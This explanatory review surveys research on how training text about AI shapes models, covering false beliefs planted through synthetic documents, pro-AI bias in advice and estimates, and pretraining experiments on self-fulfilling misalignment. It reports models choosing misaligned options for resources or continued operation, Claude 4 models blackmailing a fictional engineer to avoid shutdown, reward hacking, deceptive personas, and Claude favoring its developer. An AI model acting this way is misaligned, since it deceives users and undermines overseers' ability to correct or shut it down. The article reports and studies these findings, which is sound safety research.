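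Training on real junk text can damage more than a model's memory for facts. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports that models' general abilities declined after further training on popular or sensationalist posts from Twitter/X. Press releases about AI can also be sensationalist, but they are longer and more orderly than those posts, so the result may not apply to them.

### A source's track record

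If a model can learn that text after a certain label is worth storing, it might also learn which sources to trust. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with coded names for famous people. One training document might state that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and others contain questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always matched the questions and answers, and those with the second never did.

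The researchers then trained the model on new definitions without questions and answers to check them against. It absorbed more from the definitions that began with the reliable string, so it had learned to treat the two sources differently. The effect was small, though it grew with model size, and the model still absorbed some of the content from the unreliable source. In one test, the model learned more from definitions with a string it hadn't seen before than from those with the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

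Berglund and colleagues ran a simpler test with two fictitious news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which always gave conflicting descriptions of what a chatbot does. Other training documents showed which source was right about 40 of the 60 chatbots. When TechNews was right 75 percent of the time, the model gave TechNews's description for 92 percent of the remaining chatbots. The test measured only recall, and early attempts to make the model act on the more reliable descriptions were inconclusive.

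Both experiments gave the model plenty of evidence about who was right. Market forecasts provide much less, because most of them are about future years. A corpus might contain a few articles by critics of report publishers, like Parmenter's, but many more pages that repeat the publishers' figures without comment. So if these firms are unreliable, a model probably has little chance to learn that from outcomes.

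*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how finished models respond to claims from various sources. The models adjusted their answers more when a source was popular, but not when it was reliable. Larger and newer models were better at recognizing accurate claims but no better at recognizing reliable sources.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claims reversed the preference. In both studies the claims were in the prompt, so the results apply more directly to live search than to training.

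### False facts in synthetic documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how firmly a model can come to hold a false belief. For each of 24 false facts, the researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the result, separately for each fact. Some of the facts were plausible, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league, and others were absurd, such as gravity that weakens with the cube of distance.

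The researchers did more than ask models whether the false fact was true. If a model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked it to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued against the false fact over four turns of conversation.

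Most of the plausible false facts passed these tests. The models applied them in loosely related tasks and often defended them in the debate. In tests on another model, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens hardly changed its answers. The absurd facts held up less well. A model that had learned the false law of gravity would use it to solve physics problems, but it could pick out the error when asked to criticize a text that stated the law.

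The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Standard versions classified most of the implanted facts as true. A stricter version, trained partly on other implanted falsehoods, detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. The model had no earlier text that contradicted these.

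Several findings bear on promotional text:

- The false facts usually took hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens.
- With the total held at 40,000 documents, more variety made little difference to direct questions but greatly improved the use of the fact in related tasks. For plausible facts, repeating a much smaller set of documents worked about as well on direct questions.
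- Documents worked better when they stated the fact clearly and were consistent with each other. Looking realistic mattered much less.
- It made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none at all.
- The probability that the original model gave to a false answer was a fairly good predictor of how well the training would work.

These documents offered no evidence about which institutions were usually right, so the model had nothing new to learn about their reliability. This explains why the result on institutions seems to conflict with the experiments on reliable sources.

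Other work shows limits to such beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that models trained to adopt whatever facts appear at the start of a prompt gave in to push-back more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts Slocum and colleagues' tests to beliefs about reward hacking (getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring). Training on synthetic documents didn't stop models that learned to reward hack from also misbehaving in other ways. A model can therefore acquire a belief from documents without later behaving as intended.

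Marketing on the web is much less concentrated than these documents. Half of the training text in each experiment supported a single false claim, and all of it came at the end of the model's training. A claim in a pretraining corpus is mixed with trillions of other tokens, often including text that contradicts it. The experiments show that models can acquire lasting false beliefs from ordinary-looking documents, but they don't show that market reports are numerous or consistent enough to cause such beliefs.

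### Which claims from market reports should stick

Models are most likely to learn the claims that nearly all press releases share, such as that AI markets are growing rapidly and that AI is transforming many industries. These claims are plausible, they appear in thousands of wordings alongside different subjects, and the publishers agree on them. Some are also true, such as the claim of rapid growth, which Gartner's spending figures support. Models probably learn the claim that AI improves diagnosis less firmly, because radiologists and medical researchers also write about it.

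Exact figures should be harder for a model to learn, because they differ so much between publishers. According to *DYNAMICQA* (2024), when training text gives different values for the same thing, a model should spread its probability over several answers. Its answer might then change with the wording of the question. Naming a publisher in the question could produce that publisher's figure, if it appeared often enough in the training text.

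*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained a model on pairs of biographies that differ in a single detail, then traced both versions of the detail inside the model. The same method could be applied to two firms' differing figures for one market.

New editions of a report also create conflicts between old and new figures. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model had learned both an outdated fact and its replacement but gave the outdated one by default. Putting a date before the question led the model to give the newer fact in 61 to 81 percent of these cases. A model might likewise quote an old market value even though it has learned the new one.

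Models should be more likely to reproduce Grand View Research's 2030 forecast than either of the forecast's starting values, because the firm repeated it unchanged. They should be even more likely to reproduce UNCTAD's figure of $4.8 trillion for 2033, because officials and journalists have repeated it in their own words.

No other firm contradicts the forecast for AI in greenhouse irrigation, but if only one or two copies remain in the corpus, the model will probably never learn it. The model will still have been trained on thousands of sentences of the same form about other markets, so if someone asks how large this one will be in 2035, it could easily produce a market value and a growth rate that nobody ever published.

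## Tests of whether models overrate AI

If models have learned the claims that AI market reports share, they might rate AI too favorably in ordinary advice and estimates. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested for this in three experiments on 11 models. Seven of the models had public weights, and the others were versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. None could search the web, so their answers came from training.

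### Recommendations

The team first asked for ranked lists of five investments, subjects to study, careers or startup ideas. Each of the four areas had five questions in five wordings, such as "What are the top 5 skills to learn right now?", for a total of 100 prompts. None mentioned AI. A list counted as recommending AI if it contained an explicit term such as "machine learning" or "prompt engineering", or a compound beginning with "AI".

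AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists, usually in first place, with an average rank of 1.23. The share was about 99 percent for startups and for subjects to study, 61 percent for careers and 41 percent for investments. The counting rule may have raised the startup figure, because three of the five startup questions asked for ideas for software, products or online services, and an "AI-powered invoicing tool" would count as much as a company that trains language models.

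Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists. Some of the advice may be sound. Gartner's spending figures show rapid growth, so AI is a defensible answer to a question about promising investment themes.

### Salaries and job titles

To hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa, American employers must file an application with the Labor Department. The team selected 2,004 of these applications from fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Half had job titles that indicated AI work and half didn't, and the team matched the two halves exactly on year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. One of the 11 models in the experiment had also classified the titles as AI or non-AI. A human expert checked 200 of its labels and agreed with 190, and leaving that model out of the experiment hardly changed the results.

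The models then estimated the salary for each job. On average, their estimates were 11.0 percent above the official wage for AI jobs and 3.5 percent above it for the other jobs, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. The difference was positive for every model.

The matching might have missed some differences between AI jobs and other jobs, so the team ran a further test in which only the title changed. It used 495 pairs, each with one AI job and one non-AI job. The models estimated each job's salary twice, once with its own title and once with the other job's title.

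Suppose a model estimates $112,000 for one job with the AI title and $100,000 with the other title. For the second job, it estimates $135,000 with the AI title and $125,000 without it. The ratios are 1.12 and 1.08, and their geometric mean is

$$\sqrt{1.12 \times 1.08} \approx 1.10,$$

so the AI title raises this model's estimates for the pair by about 10 percent.

Averaged over all pairs and models, the actual increase was 10.17 percent. In the records, the AI jobs' wages were only 2.66 percent higher than those of their counterparts. Dividing one by the other gives

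$$\frac{1.1017}{1.0266} \approx 1.073,$$

an excess of about 7.3 percent. Trabelsi and colleagues conclude that the models amplify the real difference in pay instead of just reproducing it.

The test shows that the title causes the higher estimates, since the rest of the prompt stayed the same. But the team replaced the whole title, which can also convey seniority. If AI titles more often include words like "senior" or "scientist", part of the increase is unrelated to AI. Changing only the word "AI" would have better isolated its effect, but the records contained too few pairs of titles that differed by just that word.

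The figure of 2.66 percent is a bigger problem because it compares *prevailing wages* rather than the salaries employers offered. A prevailing wage is an official estimate of typical pay for an occupation in a local area at a given skill level, and H-1B employers must pay at least that much. The standard government tables don't list software developers who work on AI separately, so two developers in the same city and at the same level would normally have the same prevailing wage, even if the AI job paid 20 percent more. Since the team matched the jobs on occupation, state and wage level, the recorded wages could hardly differ.

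The prompt, however, asked for the yearly salary. A model that correctly predicted higher salaries for AI jobs would appear to overestimate them. The records also include the pay each employer offered, so anyone could repeat the analysis with those figures. If AI jobs pay about 10 percent more than their counterparts, the difference the models predicted would be accurate. The experiment shows that models associate AI titles with higher pay, but not that they exaggerate the difference.

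### Degree counts

The experiment on degrees has a sounder benchmark, the actual number of degrees and other credentials that American colleges awarded. The team compared 304 yearly records of AI programs with 304 from neighboring computing fields, such as computer science and cybersecurity. It matched the records on year, credential level, region, and size and type of institution, and roughly on the previous year's number of awards. The models received these details and estimated how many awards each program made.

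In 209 of the 608 records the answer was zero, which makes a percentage error impossible to calculate. For a prediction $\hat{y}$ and an actual count $y$, the team used

$$e = \log\left(\frac{1+\hat{y}}{1+y}\right)$$

instead. A prediction of nine for a program with four awards gives a ratio of $10/5 = 2$. A prediction of one for a program with no awards also gives 2.

This ratio was 28 percent higher for AI programs than for the matched programs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 46 percent. The 28 percent compares the two groups' ratios and isn't the percentage by which the models overpredicted AI degrees. For a program with no graduates, predicting four graduates instead of three would raise the ratio by about that much.

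Records with no figure for the previous year account for much of the effect. When the team left out these 146 records, the difference fell to 15 percent, and the confidence interval began just above zero. A new degree program may have no graduates for several years, and a model that expects AI programs to be popular could overlook the delay. The difference also varied by year. It was 54 percent in 2024 but only 18 percent in 2022 and 8 percent in 2023, and the two smaller differences could be due to chance.

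All the programs were in computing, so a preference for computing over other subjects doesn't fully explain the result. A comparison with computer science alone gave a difference of 39 percent, but it used only 84 records. There is reasonable evidence that models overestimate AI programs somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The table shows how each model did in the three experiments.

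| Model | Lists that include AI | Extra overestimate of AI salaries (percentage points) | Extra overestimate of AI degree counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 81% | 5.9 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81% | 5.6 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86% | 5.8 | 22% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 4.6 | 55% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 73% | 8.8 | 74% |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 57% | 5.0 | 23% |
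| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 7.4 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 8.0 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 4.6 | 13% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65% | 8.1 | 9% |

The models rank differently in the three columns. Gemma recommends AI most often, DeepSeek has the largest salary gap, and Claude has the largest gap for degrees. The rank correlations between pairs of columns are between −0.26 and 0.20, which is close to no relationship. A single pro-AI tendency that was stronger in some models than in others should make the same models score high in all three columns, so the three experiments may well be measuring different things. However, eleven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and five of the degree results are compatible with no effect.

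### Possible causes

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several explanations but don't test them. One is that public discourse and training data associate AI with growth and innovation. Promotional text would contribute to this association, but so would news, career advice and accurate reports about successful AI companies. All 11 models lean the same way, which could be because they learned the association from much the same web text or because they all learned correctly that AI jobs pay well.

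Another possible cause is the assistant's identity. Developers train chatbots to describe themselves as AI systems made by a particular company, which might make them favor AI. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a similar effect with companies. They asked models for the probability that the AI bubble will burst within five years. In the prompt, the user also mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies, which shouldn't affect the answer. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT showed no such difference, and Gemini's answers were slightly less favorable when the company was Google.

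When a tweet in the prompt tagged Anthropic, some of the Claude models also gave a higher probability that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. In another test, the user was choosing between two jobs and asked for research on whether interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50 percent of its answers when the duller job was at Anthropic, but in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic for the duller job.

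Identity can therefore affect what a model says about AI, most clearly in Claude's case. In these three tests, Betley and colleagues found no sign that GPT or Gemini favored its own developer. In a separate grading test, a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 did favor answers labeled as GPT-4o's over those labeled as Claude Opus 3's, but only on one of two datasets. Yet GPT and Gemini also gave higher salary estimates for AI jobs in the experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues. This makes identity less convincing as the whole explanation, but doesn't rule it out, because favoring one's developer isn't the same as favoring AI in general.

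Preference training, which uses people's ratings to teach a model which answers to give, might reward ambitious or agreeable advice. This could explain why "learn AI" ranks above "learn bookkeeping". It explains the salary and degree results less well, because training that rewards pleasing numbers should also raise the estimates for other jobs and programs.

The wording of the recommendation prompts probably also matters. All 100 asked for the "top", "best", "leading", "strongest" or "most promising" options and included a phrase like "right now". Trabelsi and colleagues cite an anonymous paper under review, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. A person who asks for a secure career in a small town might get different advice. The salary and degree prompts contained no such wording, so it can't explain those results.

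The explanations from wording and training data partly overlap. "Top 5 skills to learn right now" is a typical title for a search-optimized list, and the quality filters described earlier kept listicles at about the same rate as the average page. The phrase may lead models to mention AI because many such articles put AI first. One could check this fairly easily by searching a public corpus for lists of skills and careers, and counting how many recommend AI and in which position.

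Trabelsi and colleagues also suggest that models reinforce the pattern by learning from text that earlier models wrote. This is possible, since models now write much of the text on the web, but the experiments provide no evidence on it.

A useful next step would be to give the salary and degree prompts to versions of open models from before post-training, which some developers publish. If those versions showed the same gaps, the assistant's identity and preference training wouldn't be needed to explain them. To separate the effect of promotional text from that of everything else the models learned about AI, researchers would still have to train models with and without that text.

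### Attitudes to AGI and algorithms

Surveying models' opinions about AI is easier than measuring their errors, but the results are harder to interpret. Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025), in *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis*, gave seven models a 39-question survey about AGI, on topics such as excitement, trust and the effect on jobs. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), the models averaged 3.77, compared with 2.97 for three samples of people. GPT-4 scored highest at 4.12, and Google's Bard lowest at 3.32.

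The models answered around New Year's Day 2024, so all are now very old. The 337 human participants, mostly from Serbia, came from two university networks and a community of futurists. They may differ from the people who wrote the models' training text, most of which was presumably in English. Bojić and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from either positive stories about technology in the training data or the developers' later training, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

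In *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* (2026), Bojić recalls a student's remark that commercial models seemed more favorable to AGI than open ones, which would point to the companies' interests. The published scores don't support the remark. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard average 3.74, while the open models from Mistral and Meta average 3.86. Bojić also notes that the study didn't show deliberate manipulation.

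Models sometimes rate people above machines. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports tests from mid-2024 in which eight models rated their trust in a human expert and an algorithm for 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. On a scale from 1 to 100, every model rated the experts higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points. The algorithm's ratings were even lower when the prompt described it as an "LLM agent", which is the opposite of what AI marketing or an AI identity would seem to encourage.

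The same models behaved differently when they had to choose between an expert and an algorithm. Bo and colleagues showed them ten past predictions by each, along with the correct answers, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One had been right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The expert was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a good bettor would choose the expert and the algorithm equally often. The models instead favored the algorithm in all six tasks, placing 53 percent of their bets on it for diagnosing heart disease and 70 percent for predicting students' performance.

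The bets are better evidence of overrating than the opinions are, because each bet had a right answer. But they are only loosely connected to AI marketing. The algorithms were unnamed programs that made simple predictions, and people were writing about the merits of statistical formulas long before they wrote about chatbots.

Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with six newer models in January 2026. Earlier models had clearly favored experts in their trust ratings, but the average ratings for experts and the algorithm were now nearly equal, and models rated the algorithm higher more often than before. The newer models also bet on the better predictor more reliably, with only a slight preference for the algorithm remaining. These changes happened within about eighteen months, so results from 2024 are a poor guide to what current models say about AI.

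### Estimates of AI risk

Press releases about AI markets rarely mention catastrophic risk. If they strongly influenced models' views of that risk, one might expect models to dismiss it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine tenths of the models gave between 3.5 and 15.8 percent.

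The question came from a survey of AI researchers, whose 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent. The researchers' answers varied far more than the models', with the middle 90 percent running from 0 to 70 percent. A minority of very high estimates raised the researchers' average to 16.2 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for the models. The models' estimates of the risk were therefore higher than the researchers' by median but lower by average.

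Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the training data, including published polls, and developers' choices in post-training. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18 percent of the explanations. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13 percent at the most expensive. Kauk used only one English prompt, so other wordings might produce different numbers.

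These results are evidence against the idea that marketing has taught models to treat AI as harmless. They are weaker evidence on whether models overrate AI's abilities. In 88 percent of the answers, the most likely cause of catastrophe was loss of control over AI, a scenario that involves extremely capable systems. A model could learn to expect powerful AI from either advertisements or warnings.

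### Old hype and outdated beliefs

Old training text can also make models *underrate* AI. Most of the text in the corpus audits predates ChatGPT, and even careful authors often expected too little progress. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts greatly underestimated progress on difficult tests of mathematics and general knowledge in 2021, and forecasters underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023.

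An exaggerated claim about AI can become an underestimate as AI improves. Suppose a company claimed in 2023 that its software could do 50 percent of the tasks people do on a computer, when the best system could do only 10 percent. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. If we take that score as a rough measure of ability, a model that still repeats the company's 50 percent figure now underrates AI.

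Let $c(t)$ be AI's real ability in year $t$, and $k$ the ability someone claimed in year $t_0$. A model that repeats the claim in year $T$ makes an error of

$$k - c(T) = \bigl[k - c(t_0)\bigr] - \bigl[c(T) - c(t_0)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the original exaggeration and the second is the progress since then. In this example, the exaggeration is 40 percentage points and the progress is about 73, so the model's estimate is 33 points too low. If the developer had filtered out the advertisement and kept only an accurate report from 2023, the estimate would be 73 points too low.

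Removing old promotional text could make some of a model's beliefs about AI less accurate. But if an ability has improved little since the text was written, the text still exaggerates it. Vague claims, such as that AI is transforming an industry, contain no numbers that can go out of date. A model might therefore recommend AI for every career and still underestimate what current systems can do.

Forecasts provide some evidence that models underestimate the pace of scientific progress. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict when scientific advances in eight fields, including AI, would become public. All six tended to predict dates that were too late. The median error ranged from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4.

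One question was about the OSWorld-Verified benchmark, where the best score in April 2026 was 79.6 percent. The models had to predict when a system would reach 83 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that score in May, earlier than every model had predicted.

This may reflect general caution rather than old text about AI. The models predicted the dates of AI advances more accurately than those of advances in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine. A model could also know exactly what today's systems can do and still expect slow progress. In some respects, models overestimate AI. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models are overconfident about which tasks they can solve, and remain so as they work through tasks with several steps.

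To test for outdated beliefs directly, researchers could tell a model today's date and ask it how well the best current systems do on benchmarks. Some of the record scores should be from before the model's training data ended and some from after. If the model's estimates were too low only for the newer records, it would just lack recent information. If they were also too low for records in its training data, older text would probably be outweighing newer text, as when a model gives an outdated fact even though it has learned the new one. Asking the same questions about another fast-changing figure, such as the price of batteries, would help show whether the problem is specific to AI.

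## A pretraining experiment with and without text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested how AI discourse as a whole affects a model's behavior. They trained four models from scratch, varied the amount and kind of text about AI in the training data, and measured how often each model misbehaved. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on promotional text alone, so this is the closest available evidence.

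### The hypothesis

A pretrained model continues a text in ways typical of its training data. When a prompt begins with a statement that the model is an AI assistant, the model predicts what an AI assistant would do next. Much of its information about how AIs behave comes from novels, films, news and research. If the AIs in those texts often deceive people and resist being shut down, the model might do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that goes against the developers' intentions. Tice and colleagues take the term from a March 2025 essay by Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The mechanism would be out-of-context learning, as with the Pangolin chatbot that answered in German.

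*Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes some earlier evidence. Anthropic found that training a model on documents about reward hacking made it more likely to hack rewards. The company also reported that during training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because its training data included published transcripts from Anthropic's research on deception.

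Turner points out in the article that many kinds of AI misbehavior closely match what people had already predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may look only for the behavior they expect, or the predictions may have helped cause the behavior. Turner thinks the mechanism is probably real but called the problem "pretty hypothetical".

### The four models and the test

All four models have 6.9 billion parameters. Their pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text and their midtraining used 50 billion. Each cost about $35,000 to train. They differed in their text about AI:

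- The *unfiltered* model was trained on ordinary web text, with whatever it contained about AI.
- The *filtered* model's data left out every document that the team's keyword blocklist flagged, about 9 percent of the pretraining text. The team repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total the same.
- The *misaligned-documents* model was trained on ordinary web text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents in which an AI makes a bad choice.
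- The *aligned-documents* model had the same proportion of synthetic documents, but the AI in them makes a good choice.

Language models wrote almost 15 million of these synthetic documents, in forms such as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Each describes a situation an AI faces, what the AI does, and why it rejects the alternative.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two options each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts about AI safety. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misaligned option usually offers the AI an advantage, such as more resources or continued operation.

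The team drew 2,671 of the scenarios from articles, essays and podcasts, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents describe situations like those in the first group, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The team wrote no documents about the textbook scenarios, so results on those show whether an effect extends to situations the documents didn't describe. Small models often favor an answer because of its position, so the team asked every question with the answers in both orders and with four prompt formats.

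The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The last two columns are for prompts that contained only the question and instructions for answering it.

| Model | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
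| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned documents | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned documents | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

### Results before post-training

Filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding misaligned documents increased them by 6 points on the article questions but made no difference on the textbook questions. Adding aligned documents, which describe good behavior, reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did, and by about as much on the textbook questions as on the article questions.

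A model that guesses would choose the misaligned option half of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45 percent could partly reflect guessing. It also had the strongest tendency to choose by position. Suppose it picked the first option on 20 percent of questions regardless of content, and on the rest chose each position equally often. It would then pick the first option 60 percent of the time, which is about the limit for most of the prompts the team used. With both orders averaged, its rate of misaligned choices $m$ on the remaining questions would follow from

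$$0.20 \times 0.5 + 0.80\,m = 0.447,$$

which gives $m \approx 0.43$. Position would thus explain only one or two points of the 14-point gap. Random guessing that doesn't favor either position could explain more, but it wouldn't show up in this check.

Although the filtered model behaved better in some ways, it scored higher than the unfiltered model on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy in a personality test. The team attributes this to the model having learned little about how an AI should behave, which made its answers closer to random.

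### Results after post-training

The team gave all four models the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. This reduced the benefit of filtering to 4 points on the article questions and 5 on the textbook questions.

The benefit grew to 10 and 13 points when the prompt also stated "You are an AI assistant." On the article questions, this sentence raised the unfiltered model's rate from 35 to 41 percent but hardly changed the filtered model's. That fits the hypothesis, because the unfiltered model had learned more about AIs from the web. But the sentence didn't change the misaligned-documents model's rate, and it lowered the rate of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, from 44 to 30 percent.

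The most surprising result was that the misaligned-documents model, which made the most misaligned choices before post-training, made fewer than both the unfiltered and the filtered model afterward. One possible explanation, which Tice and colleagues take from research on toxic text, is that bad behavior is easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly.

The same kind of misaligned document led to a better final model when it was spread throughout training and a worse one when it came near the end. In further runs, the team added misaligned documents only during midtraining, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Misaligned choices on the article questions rose to 67 percent, and post-training reduced them only to 45 percent. When the team added the documents in one billion tokens of extra training after midtraining, the figures were 74 and 46 percent. The team doesn't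 have a clear explanation for the difference.

Models encounter market reports mostly in pretraining, so the main experiment is a better guide to their effect than the runs with late documents.

### Limits and criticism

The team trained each version only once, so the standard errors, mostly one or two points, measure variation between prompts, not between training runs. The unfiltered model's pretraining came from an earlier project, and the models with synthetic documents received their data in a different order. Some of the smaller differences could therefore be due to chance, although a drop from 45 to 9 percent almost certainly isn't.

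The multiple-choice questions are also far from realistic. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to choose as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions distinguish good behavior from bad, but it also means that a capable model can easily identify the answer the developers want. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in a long task with real tools.

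When the team trained the four finished models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them began to misbehave in unrelated conversations, and the aligned documents did not consistently protect against this.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* made a more general criticism before the experiment. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI escaping human control, and some readers worried that publishing it could teach models to behave that way. (The question about designing a successor is based on a passage from *AI 2027*.) The group replied that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. In Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, for example, even simple post-training removed most of the effect of the documents. The group also argued that any single text is "a drop in the ocean", and that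 developers could filter their data if the problem turned out to be real.

Tice and colleagues' results support part of this criticism, since post-training greatly reduced the benefit of filtering. But the aligned-documents model still made far fewer misaligned choices than the others. The argument about single texts is sound for one scenario or press release, but not for a genre with thousands of similar documents.

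### Follow-ups at AI companies and elsewhere

The original post-training didn't include reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which AI companies now use heavily. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test that included it. The company made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 of the aligned documents and another on 230,000 of the misaligned documents, and gave the third neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

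On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. On five of seven tests of behavior in conversation, the aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same, and each did better on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the version without added documents, perhaps because documents of either kind draw attention to the issue. In tests where the model worked as an agent, the average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining, so its results don't rule out an effect of text present from the start.

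Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that introducing an assistant's principles early in pretraining can matter a great deal. They inserted short comments into about 10 percent of the documents used to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model. In each comment, an assistant assessed the text according to a written set of principles. When the comments appeared throughout pretraining, the model made safer choices in moral dilemmas that its training hadn't covered. It didn't improve on these dilemmas when the comments appeared only in the last stage, though it did become better at resisting prompts designed to make it break its rules.

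This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that documents added late in training work well. One reason could be that their documents closely resembled their test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues' assistant commented on all kinds of web pages. If so, late training may be enough to teach a model how to act in familiar situations but not to give it values that it applies elsewhere.

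Anthropic has used the idea in its products. The company's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. It concludes that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned about AIs in pretraining. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the name Claude.

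The researchers then trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has applied methods from this research to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

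*Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, a news article, quotes Anthropic as attributing the misbehavior primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't quite establish that, because nobody trained a version of Claude without the science fiction. They do show that good examples help, but other kinds of training helped at least as much. In a set of three tests, Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehavior from 22 percent to about 1 percent with a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas.

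Other researchers have used midtraining documents to influence what a model learns later. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents about different behavioral guidelines. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine bad behavior to prompts containing a certain invented word. They trained a model on documents explaining that AIs may misbehave when the word is present, then on harmful advice with the word in the prompt. Without the word, a model with 120 billion parameters gave risky advice about 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. But the method didn't work reliably on models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and a simpler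 method that used only prompts did better.

### What this means for promotional text

The results don't show whether promotional text makes a model more or less likely to misbehave. The filter removed marketing, news, research and fiction together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the 14-point drop. For example, removing the other text could have lowered the rate by 17 points while removing marketing raised it by 3. The filter also probably missed some cheerful marketing, because its blocklist mainly targeted negative descriptions of AI.

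The aligned documents describe an AI that faces a difficult choice, considers the harmful option and rejects it for stated reasons. Market reports are also positive about AI, but the AI in them "improves diagnostic accuracy" without having to choose anything, so they are not a naturally occurring version of the aligned documents.

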